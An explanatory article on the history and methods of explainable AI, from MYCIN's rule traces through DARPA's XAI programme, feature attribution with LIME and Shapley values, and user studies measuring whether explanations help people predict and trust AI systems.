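# Explainable AI and the demand for machine reasoning that people can follow in science and mathematics

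## Why machines were asked to give reasons

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science that tries to make AI systems give reasons for their outputs in terms people can follow. In the 1970s, researchers worked on this for medical advice programs built from rules that doctors had supplied. Today they work on it mostly for neural networks, whose makers can list every number inside them but often cannot tell why a network gave a particular answer.

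In science and mathematics, people want to understand how a machine reached its answer and to have reason to believe the answer is correct. A chemist whose model predicts that a molecule will kill a bacterium may want to know which features of the molecule led to that prediction. She also wants evidence that the prediction is correct, which she can get by testing the molecule on the bacteria, even if she doesn't know how the model works. Understanding and verification are even easier to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check an argument line by line without anyone having followed it. In 2026, AI systems produced some proofs that passed such a check before any person understood them.

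### Rules that a program could print

An expert system is a program that holds specialists' knowledge as explicit if–then rules. The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors identify infections and choose antibiotics. Under Rule 9, if an organism is round and has a negative Gram stain (a laboratory dye test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8 out of 1, that it is *Neisseria*.

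Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that drew conclusions about the organism's identity. Any condition still unknown became a new goal, and if no rule could settle it, the program asked the doctor. It also kept a record of these steps, which the doctor could inspect. If the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital and the doctor typed WHY, it printed the rule it was trying to apply and separated the conditions already met from the one still open. A second WHY showed the next goal up. HOW worked in the other direction. If the doctor asked how the program had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question she had answered.

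MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own retrospective, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team then saw that an English version would be useful to a doctor. They later gave five reasons for wanting a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Part of their argument was that a doctor is morally and legally responsible for what she prescribes, so she has to know the basis of a program's advice well enough to act on it as her own.

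In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen demands on a consultation program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" ranked fourteenth, at −0.45. More than half of these physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 61 of the 149 other physicians who received the questionnaire returned it, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The physicians' stated preferences may also differ from what would have changed their practice.

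The printed rules explained rather little, as William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, found when he tried to teach medical students with them. One rule reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the drug settles in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN contained none of this information, so it could print the rule but couldn't tell a student why the rule was right. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that early on he, too, knew what all the words in the rule meant without seeing why it was correct.

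Some true answers gave no medical reason at all. A doctor might wonder why the program's question about the patient's drinking came before the one about steroids. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered them, so the only reason was that someone had typed in Rule 535 before Rule 543. In the program's defence, Clancey adds that when he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, the physicians very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. Experts seem to drop the intermediate steps because those steps hardly change from one patient to the next, and the rules they dictated lacked them too.

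*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, credits Moore and Swartout with the phrase "recap as explanation" myth, meaning the belief that replaying a program's steps is enough to explain its advice. The replay may be true and still miss what the user wanted to know. Practical problems, rather than poor explanations, kept MYCIN out of hospitals. The main ones the review lists for 1975 to 1980 are that clinics and wards had no computer terminals, someone had to enter all the patient data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

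Expert systems lost favour, and according to the same review, researchers did little work on explanation from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. Machine learning revived interest in the subject, and some of the earlier researchers returned to it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists his contributions to DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021.

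### What a trained network computes

A second weakness of expert systems, unrelated to explanation, was that people had to write the knowledge in by hand. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) identifies this as a limit on how far many early systems could grow or adapt. In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples instead of rules, along with a procedure that adjusts numbers until the outputs fit the examples.

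A neural network that reads handwritten digits, the example in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), shows how this goes. Say that each picture has 28 by 28 pixels, so that the input is 784 brightness values, $x_1$ to $x_{784}$. A unit in the next layer (a "neuron", though it is only a small calculation) multiplies each value by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and puts the sum through a simple function $f$, which might for instance replace negative sums by zero:

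$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{784}x_{784} + b)$$

A toy network might have 100 such neurons, followed by ten output neurons, one per digit, which process the 100 results in much the same way. The network's answer is the digit with the highest output. The network has 79,510 adjustable numbers, which start out random, so its first answers are no better than guesses. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and measures the error. A method called backpropagation then calculates, from the output layer back to the input, how a small change in each number would alter that error. Each number is moved slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats until the network reads most digits correctly.

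Neural networks are hard to understand even when nothing about them is secret. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often write the training code themselves. Anyone can inspect the trained network's weights, but no one can survey them, meaning take them in together and see what they amount to. More precisely, according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), it remains unclear how that particular set of weights carries out the procedure the network has learned, even though every weight is available and the network runs on a computer.

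Suppose the weight between pixel 341 and neuron 57 is −0.83. Knowing this does almost nothing to explain why the network classified a certain picture as a 7, because the weight's effect depends on the pixel's brightness, the 783 other products in the same sum, and what each output neuron does with the result. The weight also has no meaningful name. In ordinary software, a programmer gives a quantity a name such as "last_character_typed", but *Deep Learning* (2018) observes that a network's developers can identify a parameter only by its position.

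A person could still write out all 79,400 multiplications for one picture, and that trace would be more complete than anything MYCIN printed. But MYCIN's trace was readable because a person had put "Gram stain" into the rule, while the multiplications do not correspond to anything people have a word for. In that sense, learned models lacked even the poor explanations that users of expert systems had complained about. Mueller and colleagues wrote that builders of current systems might struggle to produce the kind of explanation that researchers had already found inadequate in the early 1980s.

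The procedure for training a network is clear, but *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how the network learned what it did.

### The vocabulary

This condition is called opacity. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes it as not knowing how the algorithms work, or why they produce the output they do. More exactly, a process is opaque to a person who cannot follow the steps that matter, because there are too many, they come in a form that means nothing to her, or someone keeps them secret. Recognising a friend's voice from one word on the telephone is opaque even to the person who does it. Secrecy is easy to remedy, at least in principle, since a bank could publish its credit formula. Publishing a network's weights would not help in the same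 way, and *Public Constitutional AI* accordingly treats the "natural opacity" of some deep learning methods as the most challenging kind.

An explanation of a model describes what caused a particular output or how the model behaves in general. A justification gives grounds for believing that a result is true, whatever process produced it. Suppose your bathroom scales read 84 kilograms because one corner is resting on the bath mat. The mat explains the reading and gives you a reason to disbelieve it. If a second pair of scales also reads 84, you have some justification for the figure but no explanation of how either pair produced it. Researchers do not always use the words this way. Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, while Mueller and colleagues insist on separating them but often use "justification" to mean the reasons a system gives for a particular decision.

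A person understands something when she can use an explanation of it, above all to say what would happen if something were different. A baker who understands yeast expects the dough to rise late in a cold kitchen, while one who only follows the recipe has to wait and see. Feeling that one has understood is a weaker sign of understanding. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat glucose", and so remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biologists later discredited this explanation, though it still led students to the right diagnosis.

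Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do its job even when one cannot watch it, whereas reliance means acting on the system's output. Either can occur without the other. For example, a driver who has no map may follow a satnav that she distrusts. Ideally, users of AI would rely on it appropriately, accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The MYCIN team hoped that people who saw how the system reached its conclusions on several test cases, and found the process reasonable, would be more likely to trust it on new ones. But greater trust would not necessarily mean that people trusted the system in the right cases.

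A mathematical proof is a chain of statements ending in the theorem, where each statement is an axiom, a definition, an earlier theorem or a logical consequence of the lines before it. For example, any two even numbers can be written as $2a$ and $2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, and their sum is $2(a+b)$, which is also even. Proofs in journals skip steps that a trained reader can supply, and other mathematicians check them by reading. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which an author writes the proof in a fully specified logical language, so checking it does not depend on a reader filling in gaps. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and a proof can pass without anyone having understood it.

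This history raises three questions. What did the explainable AI programmes achieve, given that MYCIN's builders had the easier task and were still dissatisfied with the result? How does explaining a model differ from justifying its outputs, and can one replace the other? When may people rely on outputs they cannot follow? Even while DARPA was funding work on explanations, not everyone assumed that people need them before they can rely on a system. *Deep Learning* calls it unclear how much opacity matters in the long run, because a robust, self-contained system might not need transparency, while engineers who have to debug a network inside a larger system could find it crucial.

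## What DARPA's explainable AI programme set out to do

DARPA's planners thought that AI had become hard to explain partly because more successful learned models had replaced rule-based systems like MYCIN. The rule-based systems had been too expensive to build and had failed in messy real conditions, while the learned models worked better but were harder to explain. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asked researchers for new learning methods that people could understand, with little loss of accuracy.

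DARPA drew up the programme in 2015, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Research began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. David Gunning, the programme manager, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory described its aims and first year in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because they also wanted to study the psychology of explanation.

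### Six questions, and why a defence agency asked them

The programme was meant for end users, people who depend on a system's output and usually had no part in building it. Gunning's (2016) slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that such a user might have. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a single output. "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" are about the system's general behaviour. The sixth question is "How do I correct an error?"

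Not all of these questions require an explanation of the model. If a network that finds vehicles in photographs misses 40 of 100 trucks at night and 3 of 100 by day, the user has a fair answer to "When do you fail?" without knowing how the network works. But test results cover only the conditions tested. DARPA hoped that users who knew a system's reasons could also anticipate its behaviour in other conditions.

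That hope mattered to the military for two kinds of work. Intelligence analysts use software that searches large collections of data and recommends items to them. They must decide which to report as evidence and which to investigate further, but the software often raises false alarms and can become less accurate as the data change. Operators of autonomous vehicles must decide when to use a machine on missions its designers didn't foresee.

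DARPA also had an institutional motive. In a 2018 budget document, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, the agency argued that developers, users and senior leaders had to feel confident enough to deploy AI systems. This resembles the MYCIN team's interest in acceptance and persuasion. It is also in tension with the aim of appropriate trust, because an explanation that reveals a serious weakness should make a senior leader less willing to deploy the system.

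### Teams, tasks and money

DARPA funded 11 teams to build explainable systems. Each system needed an explainable model and an explanation interface to present the reasons to the user, so Gunning asked every team to combine specialists in machine learning and human–computer interaction. A twelfth team, led by Robert Hoffman at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and included William Clancey of the MYCIN project. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's independent evaluator.

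The teams worked in two challenge areas. In data analysis, a system learned to classify events in video, text and other material. Gunning's example was footage of "two trucks performing a loading activity", which an analyst might or might not report. In autonomy, a system learned to carry out simulated missions through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. An operator would review its explanations afterwards and decide which tasks to give it next. Five teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomy and three on both.

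Many of the test problems were not military. According to Gunning's (2017) programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the University of Texas at Dallas team planned to recognise activities in videos of biology laboratories and of people cooking, while other teams used strategy games such as StarCraft. The teams could choose their own problems for the first 18 months. For the remaining 30 months, the plan was to compare the teams on common problems set by the evaluator.

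In 2016 Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each receiving about \$800,000 to \$2 million a year. Eleven teams at those rates would cost \$8.8 million to \$22 million a year, and DARPA's budget figures mostly fall within that range. DARPA listed \$11.1 million for fiscal year 2017. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists \$17.4 million for 2018 and \$18.8 million for 2019, both below the figures in the previous year's document, and requests \$26.1 million for 2020. The total is about \$73 million over four fiscal years, if Congress granted the 2020 request in full, and it presumably also had to cover the psychology team and the evaluation.

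DARPA was also funding a different approach to the question "When can I trust you?" through its Assured Autonomy programme, which it called an outgrowth of XAI. The programme looked for ways to guarantee that learning systems would stay within safety limits, using mathematical verification and simulated tests. Such a guarantee would justify relying on a system even if no operator could follow its decisions. DARPA budgeted \$17.5 million for the programme for 2019, nearly as much as for XAI.

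### The assumed trade-off

The programme's best-known chart plots learning performance against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but unexplainable end. Decision trees are at the opposite end. They reach an answer through a series of simple questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. DARPA wrote of an "inherent tension" between the two qualities and wanted a range of methods, so that future developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for explainability, or perhaps get more of both.

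The chart shows an assumption rather than a measurement. The axes have no units, and Gunning labelled explainability "notional". Matt Turek of DARPA still called the whole trade-off notional in his later slides, *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. The size of the trade-off probably depends heavily on the task. A short list of rules may do well on a table of twenty medical measurements, each meaningful to a doctor, but it would do badly on raw photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing.

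DARPA proposed three routes to better explanations, which it called deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. These were examples, and bidders could combine them or suggest others.

**Deep explanation** changes a deep network, or adds another network to it, so that it learns features or produces explanations that people can understand. One method that DARPA cited, by Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, adapts image-captioning software. One network identifies the bird in a photograph. A second network, trained on human-written descriptions of birds, uses the image features and predicted species to write a sentence word by word. Training rewards sentences both for resembling the human descriptions and for mentioning details that distinguish the species. Gunning's slides illustrate the result with "This is a Downy Woodpecker because it is a black and white bird", followed by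 a mention of the red spot on its crown.

The sentence is easy to understand and may be true of the bird, but it might not be faithful, which means accurately describing what caused the model's output. The first network could have relied on the tree bark behind the bird, and the second could have merely learned that people mention red crowns when they describe this species. DARPA noted that such a method does not necessarily identify the features that the original network uses.

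**Interpretable models** are simple enough in form for a person to follow the computation directly. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, a method that Benjamin Letham and colleagues had applied to predicting strokes. A made-up list might look like this:

- If the patient is over 75 and has had a stroke before, the risk is 40%.
- Otherwise, if she has high blood pressure, the risk is 15%.
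- Otherwise, the risk is 4%.

An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and no earlier stroke doesn't meet the conditions in the top line, so her risk is 15%. To learn such a list, the program collects combinations of conditions that are common in the patient records, then searches through orderings of them, favouring short lists that fit the records well. The percentages also come from the records. If 400 patients reach the line about blood pressure and 60 of them had strokes, the estimate is about 15%.

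Here the explanation is faithful because it is the computation itself. But the list has the weakness that Clancey found in MYCIN's tetracycline rule, because it leaves out why high blood pressure should matter and whether lowering it would prevent a stroke.

**Model induction** infers an explanation from an opaque model's behaviour without changing the model. The explanation is called post-hoc because it is produced after the fact. DARPA's example was LIME, by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by hiding parts of a picture, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more influence to copies close to the original. The weights show which parts of the input raised or lowered the output.

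Consider a toy model that reports "loading" (an output of 1) only if a video frame contains both a truck and a forklift. If either is missing, the output is 0. For a frame that contains both, there are four possible copies: the original, one without the truck, one without the forklift, and one with neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is

$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\,\text{truck} + \tfrac12\,\text{forklift},$$

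where each word stands for 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. The truck and the forklift each get a weight of one half, but the formula is wrong by a quarter on every copy. If we leave out the empty frame because it is furthest from the original, the formula becomes $-1 + \text{truck} + \text{forklift}$, which fits the other three copies perfectly. Both weights have doubled, although the model and the frame are the same as before.

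### Dividing the credit

LIME's weights are an example of feature attribution, a type of post-hoc explanation that scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Another way to calculate these contributions comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who win something together should divide it. He proposed imagining the players arriving one at a time, noting how much each adds, and averaging that amount over every possible order of arrival.

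To apply this to a model, treat the features as the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features already there, and $|S|$ is the number of those features. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

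The toy model has only two orders. If the truck arrives first, the output stays at 0, and it rises to 1 when the forklift joins it. If the forklift arrives first, the truck makes the difference. The truck's value is therefore

$$\varphi_{\text{truck}} = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = \tfrac12,$$

and the forklift's is also one half. Together they account for the whole difference between the output for the full frame and the output for the empty one.

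Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, players who contribute identically must get the same share, a player who never adds anything must get nothing, and if two games are added together, each player's share of the combined game must be the sum of their shares in the two. This makes the Shapley value a principled way of dividing credit, but it doesn't define an "absent" feature. In the calculation above, the absent truck wasn't in the frame. A program might instead treat the truck as unknown and average the model's output over typical frames.

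Suppose half of those frames contain a truck and one in ten contains a forklift, independently of each other. The average output is 0.05 if we know nothing about the frame, 0.1 if we know only that there is a truck, 0.5 if we know only that there is a forklift, and 1 if we know there are both. The truck's value is now $\tfrac12(0.1-0.05)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.275$, and the forklift's is 0.675. The forklift gets more credit because forklifts are rarer, even though the model treats the two objects the same way.

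Calculating the values exactly soon becomes impractical. The 784 pixels of the handwritten digit in the earlier example can be present or absent in about $10^{236}$ combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them, unless the model's form allows a shortcut.

An attribution can still be useful to an analyst. If the date stamp in the corner of the frame got a large share of the credit for "loading", she would have good reason to suspect that the model had learned an accidental pattern in its training data. But an object's share of the credit can differ from the effect of removing it. In the toy model, the truck's share is one half, but removing it would reduce the output to 0. In a model that reports "loading" if it detects a truck *or* a forklift, removing the truck from a frame with both wouldn't change the output, yet the Shapley values, measured against an empty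 frame, are again one half each. The analyst can't tell from these values alone which of the two models she is using.

She also can't tell from them whether the report is true. The truck and the forklift may both be idle in a car park, in which case the attribution correctly describes how the model reached a wrong answer.

### How to tell whether an explanation works

DARPA called the measurement of explanations a research challenge in its own right. It would be convenient to calculate a model's explainability automatically, Gunning and Aha wrote, but the test had to be whether explanations helped people, and that required experiments with users. DARPA's framework had five kinds of measure:

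| Measure | What the evaluator would look for |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do |
| Task performance | Whether users make better decisions with the explanation |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users rely on the system when they should |
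| Correctability | Whether users can find and correct the system's errors |

A mental model is a user's own idea of how the system works. Asking users to predict the system's next output is a harder test of this idea than asking whether they found the explanation clear. Correctability counted only as "extra credit" because DARPA thought most machine learning of the time could not achieve it.

Any measure of trust had to be able to fall as well as rise. Suppose an analyst receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. If she accepts them all, she makes 80 correct decisions. If the explanations lead her to reject 15 of the 20 wrong ones, but also 5 of the right ones, she makes 90. Explanations that only increased her confidence would move her back towards 80. Hoffman's team therefore expected users to start with a mixture of trust and mistrust, which would become appropriate trust as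 their mental models improved.

The evaluator planned four conditions for the first round of experiments. Users would work with the new system with full, partial or no explanations, and with a standard system that gave no explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations add. The evaluator included the standard system because a team might have sacrificed accuracy to make its model explainable. If users made 85 correct decisions with the explanations and 75 without them, but 88 with the standard system, the new system would be the worse choice even though its explanations helped.

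None of the five measures directly checks whether an explanation is faithful. DARPA even suggested in its call for proposals that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The prediction test would catch some unfaithful explanations. If the bird network really relies on tree bark, users who believe the sentence about the red crown would wrongly expect it to recognise a woodpecker on a garden feeder. But if every test photograph shows a woodpecker on a tree, their predictions will be right and the false explanation will pass.

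## What the DARPA programme found, and what later programmes asked for

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to slides presented in 2021 by Turek, who led the programme at its end. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or over video. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that developers of explainable AI often skip testing on people.

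Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. An analyst who can see that two trucks are loading gains nothing from a heat map highlighting them. Explanations also take effort to read, and Turek reports that this effort could make users perform worse. So an explanation had to save more effort than it took to read, which probably rules out explanations for many easy tasks, as well as many complicated explanations.

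Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases. This makes sense because when a user would already accept a correct answer, an explanation can't improve her decision and might lead her to reject it. Turek adds that measured results could change over time, so a single session may be a poor guide to how someone will use a system after a month.

These lessons are very general, and Turek lists them without effect sizes. The individual teams' studies give a better idea of how much explanations helped, and with what.

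### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

A team led from Rutgers University explained an image classifier by showing people examples from its training data. Their paper, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), treats the choice of examples as a teaching problem. Their program picks examples by predicting what a simulated learner would conclude from them. The simulated learner is a second neural network that stands in for the human user.

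Let $d^*$ be a picture, $y^*$ the classifier's answer, and $\tau$ a possible set of examples. The program selects a set with probability

$$P_T(\tau \mid y^*, d^*) \propto f_L(y^* \mid d^*, \tau),$$

where $f_L$ is the probability that the simulated learner, after studying the examples, gives the same answer as the classifier. If one set leads the learner to that answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, the program is three times as likely to choose the first. The same method can select pixels instead of whole pictures. The result is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output, and in this case it is mathematically the same as an existing feature attribution method.

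In one trial, participants saw a picture of a barn with a weathervane and had to predict whether the classifier had labelled it a barn or a flagpole. The classifier had wrongly chosen flagpole. The explanation consisted of two training pictures of barns, two of flagpoles, and saliency maps for all five pictures. The map for the test picture showed that the classifier had given more weight to the weathervane than to the building, which was a clue that it had misclassified the picture.

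The experiment had 15 conditions and 631 participants. The main comparison was between 66 people who saw examples and maps and 76 who saw only the picture and the two possible answers. Each person judged about 150 pictures without being told whether their predictions were right. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was wrong twice as often as it was right.

| Share of predictions that were correct | No explanation | Examples and maps |
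|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Pictures the classifier got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Pictures the classifier got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. This assumption predicts the classifier's answers well when it is right but badly when it is wrong. The explanations made people more suspicious, so they anticipated about 11 more of every 100 mistakes, but they also wrongly expected a mistake in about 6 more of every 100 correct answers.

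The five-point gain in the experiment comes from a set of pictures on which the classifier made an unusually large number of mistakes. If the rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would improve people's predictions overall only for a classifier that was wrong on more than about 36% of pictures. For a classifier that was right nine times out of ten, people would predict about 75% of its answers with explanations and about 80% without them. The rates might well change, since people who worked with a better classifier could come to doubt it less. Missing a mistake may also do much more harm than doubting a correct answer, in which case the extra suspicion could be worthwhile anyway.

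Examples helped people predict the classifier's correct answers in unfamiliar categories, because someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from examples. Maps were better at revealing mistakes in familiar categories, since people need to know what a barn looks like to notice that the classifier is relying on the wrong part of it.

The Rutgers team also worked with GE Healthcare on a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest images. According to Turek, radiologists who saw the explanations could predict the classifier's answer better than they could predict the condition. This is a success by the programme's standards, because the radiologists had learned how the classifier behaved. But a radiologist who correctly predicts the classifier's answer still has to determine whether the lung has collapsed.

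### Finding faults in a game-playing agent

Oregon State University's team wanted users to be able to decide when to let an AI agent act for them. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* how a disappointing first experiment led them to change both the agent and the way people used its explanations.

In the first experiment, 124 people watched an agent choose which quarter of a game map to attack. One group got no explanation, a second saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars that broke down the rewards it expected from each action, and a fourth saw both. People tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it and any explanation, and at the end they wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

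Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The reward bars helped prediction more than the saliency maps did, but in every group the success rate varied greatly from one decision to the next. The study found no evidence that people in any group got better at predicting as the session went on. This is discouraging because DARPA had hoped explanations of past decisions would help users predict future ones.

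Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent picture of the game. So they built one that plans ahead, for a two-player game based on StarCraft II. At each turn, it works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network scores the agent's possible moves, and the agent keeps the best 20.
2. The same network scores the opponent's replies, and the agent keeps the best 10.
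3. A second network predicts the state of the game after each combination of moves.
4. The agent repeats the process once more from those predicted states, with fewer moves.
5. A third network estimates the chances of winning from each final state, and the agent works backwards to choose its move, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for it.

The result is a tree of possible futures that a person can look at. The full tree is a faithful explanation of the decision because the agent used it to decide, but it is too large to show on a screen, so users saw only five of the 20 moves. The three networks also remain opaque. A user can see that the agent estimates a 99% chance of winning after some move, but not why the third network produced that figure.

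In a study with 22 students, the 11 who saw the new agent's tree made 48 remarks that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning. The 11 who saw a comparable agent that didn't plan ahead made 20 such remarks. The difference doesn't show much, because the groups were small and the tree gave people more to comment on.

The researchers then noticed that people trying to work out how the agent reasoned also had to invent a method for doing so. In the 1970s, the US Army had developed the after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what should have happened in an exercise, what did happen and why. Oregon State adapted it for judging AI agents and called it After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. A facilitator explains the game and the agent's aim. For each decision, the user then considers what should happen, describes what did happen, tries to explain it, and records what she has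 learned. At the end, she draws general lessons from all the decisions.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a course in AI. A coin toss decided who would use it. Both groups watched the agent lose a game, predicted its moves at two points, and searched the same tree for problems in its reasoning. The AAR/AI group also had to explain why the agent acted as it did and say what they would change. They could label the problems they found, but had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

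The tree contained ten known faults, based on mistakes the agent had made, though the researchers exaggerated some that were hard to see. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two new "immortals", a type of soldier, when the opponent had only one building that could make them, at a rate of one per round. In another, the agent estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one marine and 0.1% if it bought two.

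People who used AAR/AI reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. Their average score for finding the ten known faults was 23%, compared with 8%, and a larger share of their reports was correct (18% compared with 12%). Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. AAR/AI users' average score was about three times the other group's.

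This is good evidence that a procedure can make an explanation more useful. Some of the effect may come from asking people more questions, which would encourage them to keep looking, but that is arguably how the procedure is supposed to work. Both groups still did badly. Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three quarters of the ten faults, and over 80% of their reports didn't match any of them. Some of those reports may have been reasonable criticisms, since the researchers had told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." Because everyone saw the tree, the experiment can't show how much the tree helped.

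The faults people did find also depended on what they already knew. A player who knows the rules can see that one building can't produce two immortals in a round, but someone who doesn't know them would see nothing wrong with the same faithful explanation.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

The team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) studied trust more directly. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. A person first opened bottles while wearing a glove that recorded the hand's positions and forces, and the robot learned two models from these recordings. The symbolic model is a kind of grammar that specifies the order in which steps such as "grasp" and "twist" can occur. The haptic (touch-based) model predicts what a person would do next given the forces on the gripper.

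The robot combines the two models. As a simplified example, suppose the haptic model gives "pull" a probability of 0.6 and "twist" 0.4, while the grammar gives them 0.1 and 0.9 at that stage. Multiplying the numbers gives 0.06 for "pull" and 0.36 for "twist", so the robot twists. The robot did best when it used both models, and it could open types of bottle it had not seen before.

The researchers then asked 150 people to watch the robot attempt to open a bottle. One group saw only the video. Others also saw the symbolic steps as they happened, a display of what the gripper was sensing, or both. The last group read a written summary after the robot had finished. Cosmos reports that the researchers measured trust in two ways. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle, and they predicted what it would do with a new type of bottle.

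People trusted the robot most when they saw both the steps and the gripper display, and the steps mattered more. The written summary produced no more trust than the video alone. Two members of the team, Mark Edmonds and Yixin Zhu, concluded in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* that the explanations that build trust are not necessarily based on the parts of the system that make it perform well. The robot needed its sense of touch to do the job properly, but the list of steps did more to reassure people.

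Edmonds and Zhu present this as a reason to design for both performance and trust, but it could also be a reason for concern. If a clear list of steps reassures people regardless of how well the robot can feel the cap, they might trust a robot with a broken sensor nearly as much as one with a working one. We can't rule this out from the rating alone. The prediction test is more informative, but someone can correctly predict that a robot will twist the cap without knowing whether the bottle will open.

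### What happened to the accuracy trade-off

DARPA had assumed that developers would have to give up some accuracy to get explanations. Turek's main counterexample is Guided Zoom, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses explanations to correct a classifier. It finds the parts of a picture that led to the classifier's first answer and compares them with the evidence the classifier relied on for that category during training. If the classifier identified an aircraft variant by its tail, but in training had identified that variant by its wings, Guided Zoom may switch to a different answer.

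| Type of picture | Standard network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

For birds, this reduces the number of mistakes per 100 pictures from about 18 to 15, so methods developed for explanation can make a system more accurate. But this doesn't refute the trade-off in DARPA's chart, which was between opaque networks and models that people can follow directly, because Guided Zoom leaves the network as opaque as before and adds a second stage that checks its predictions.

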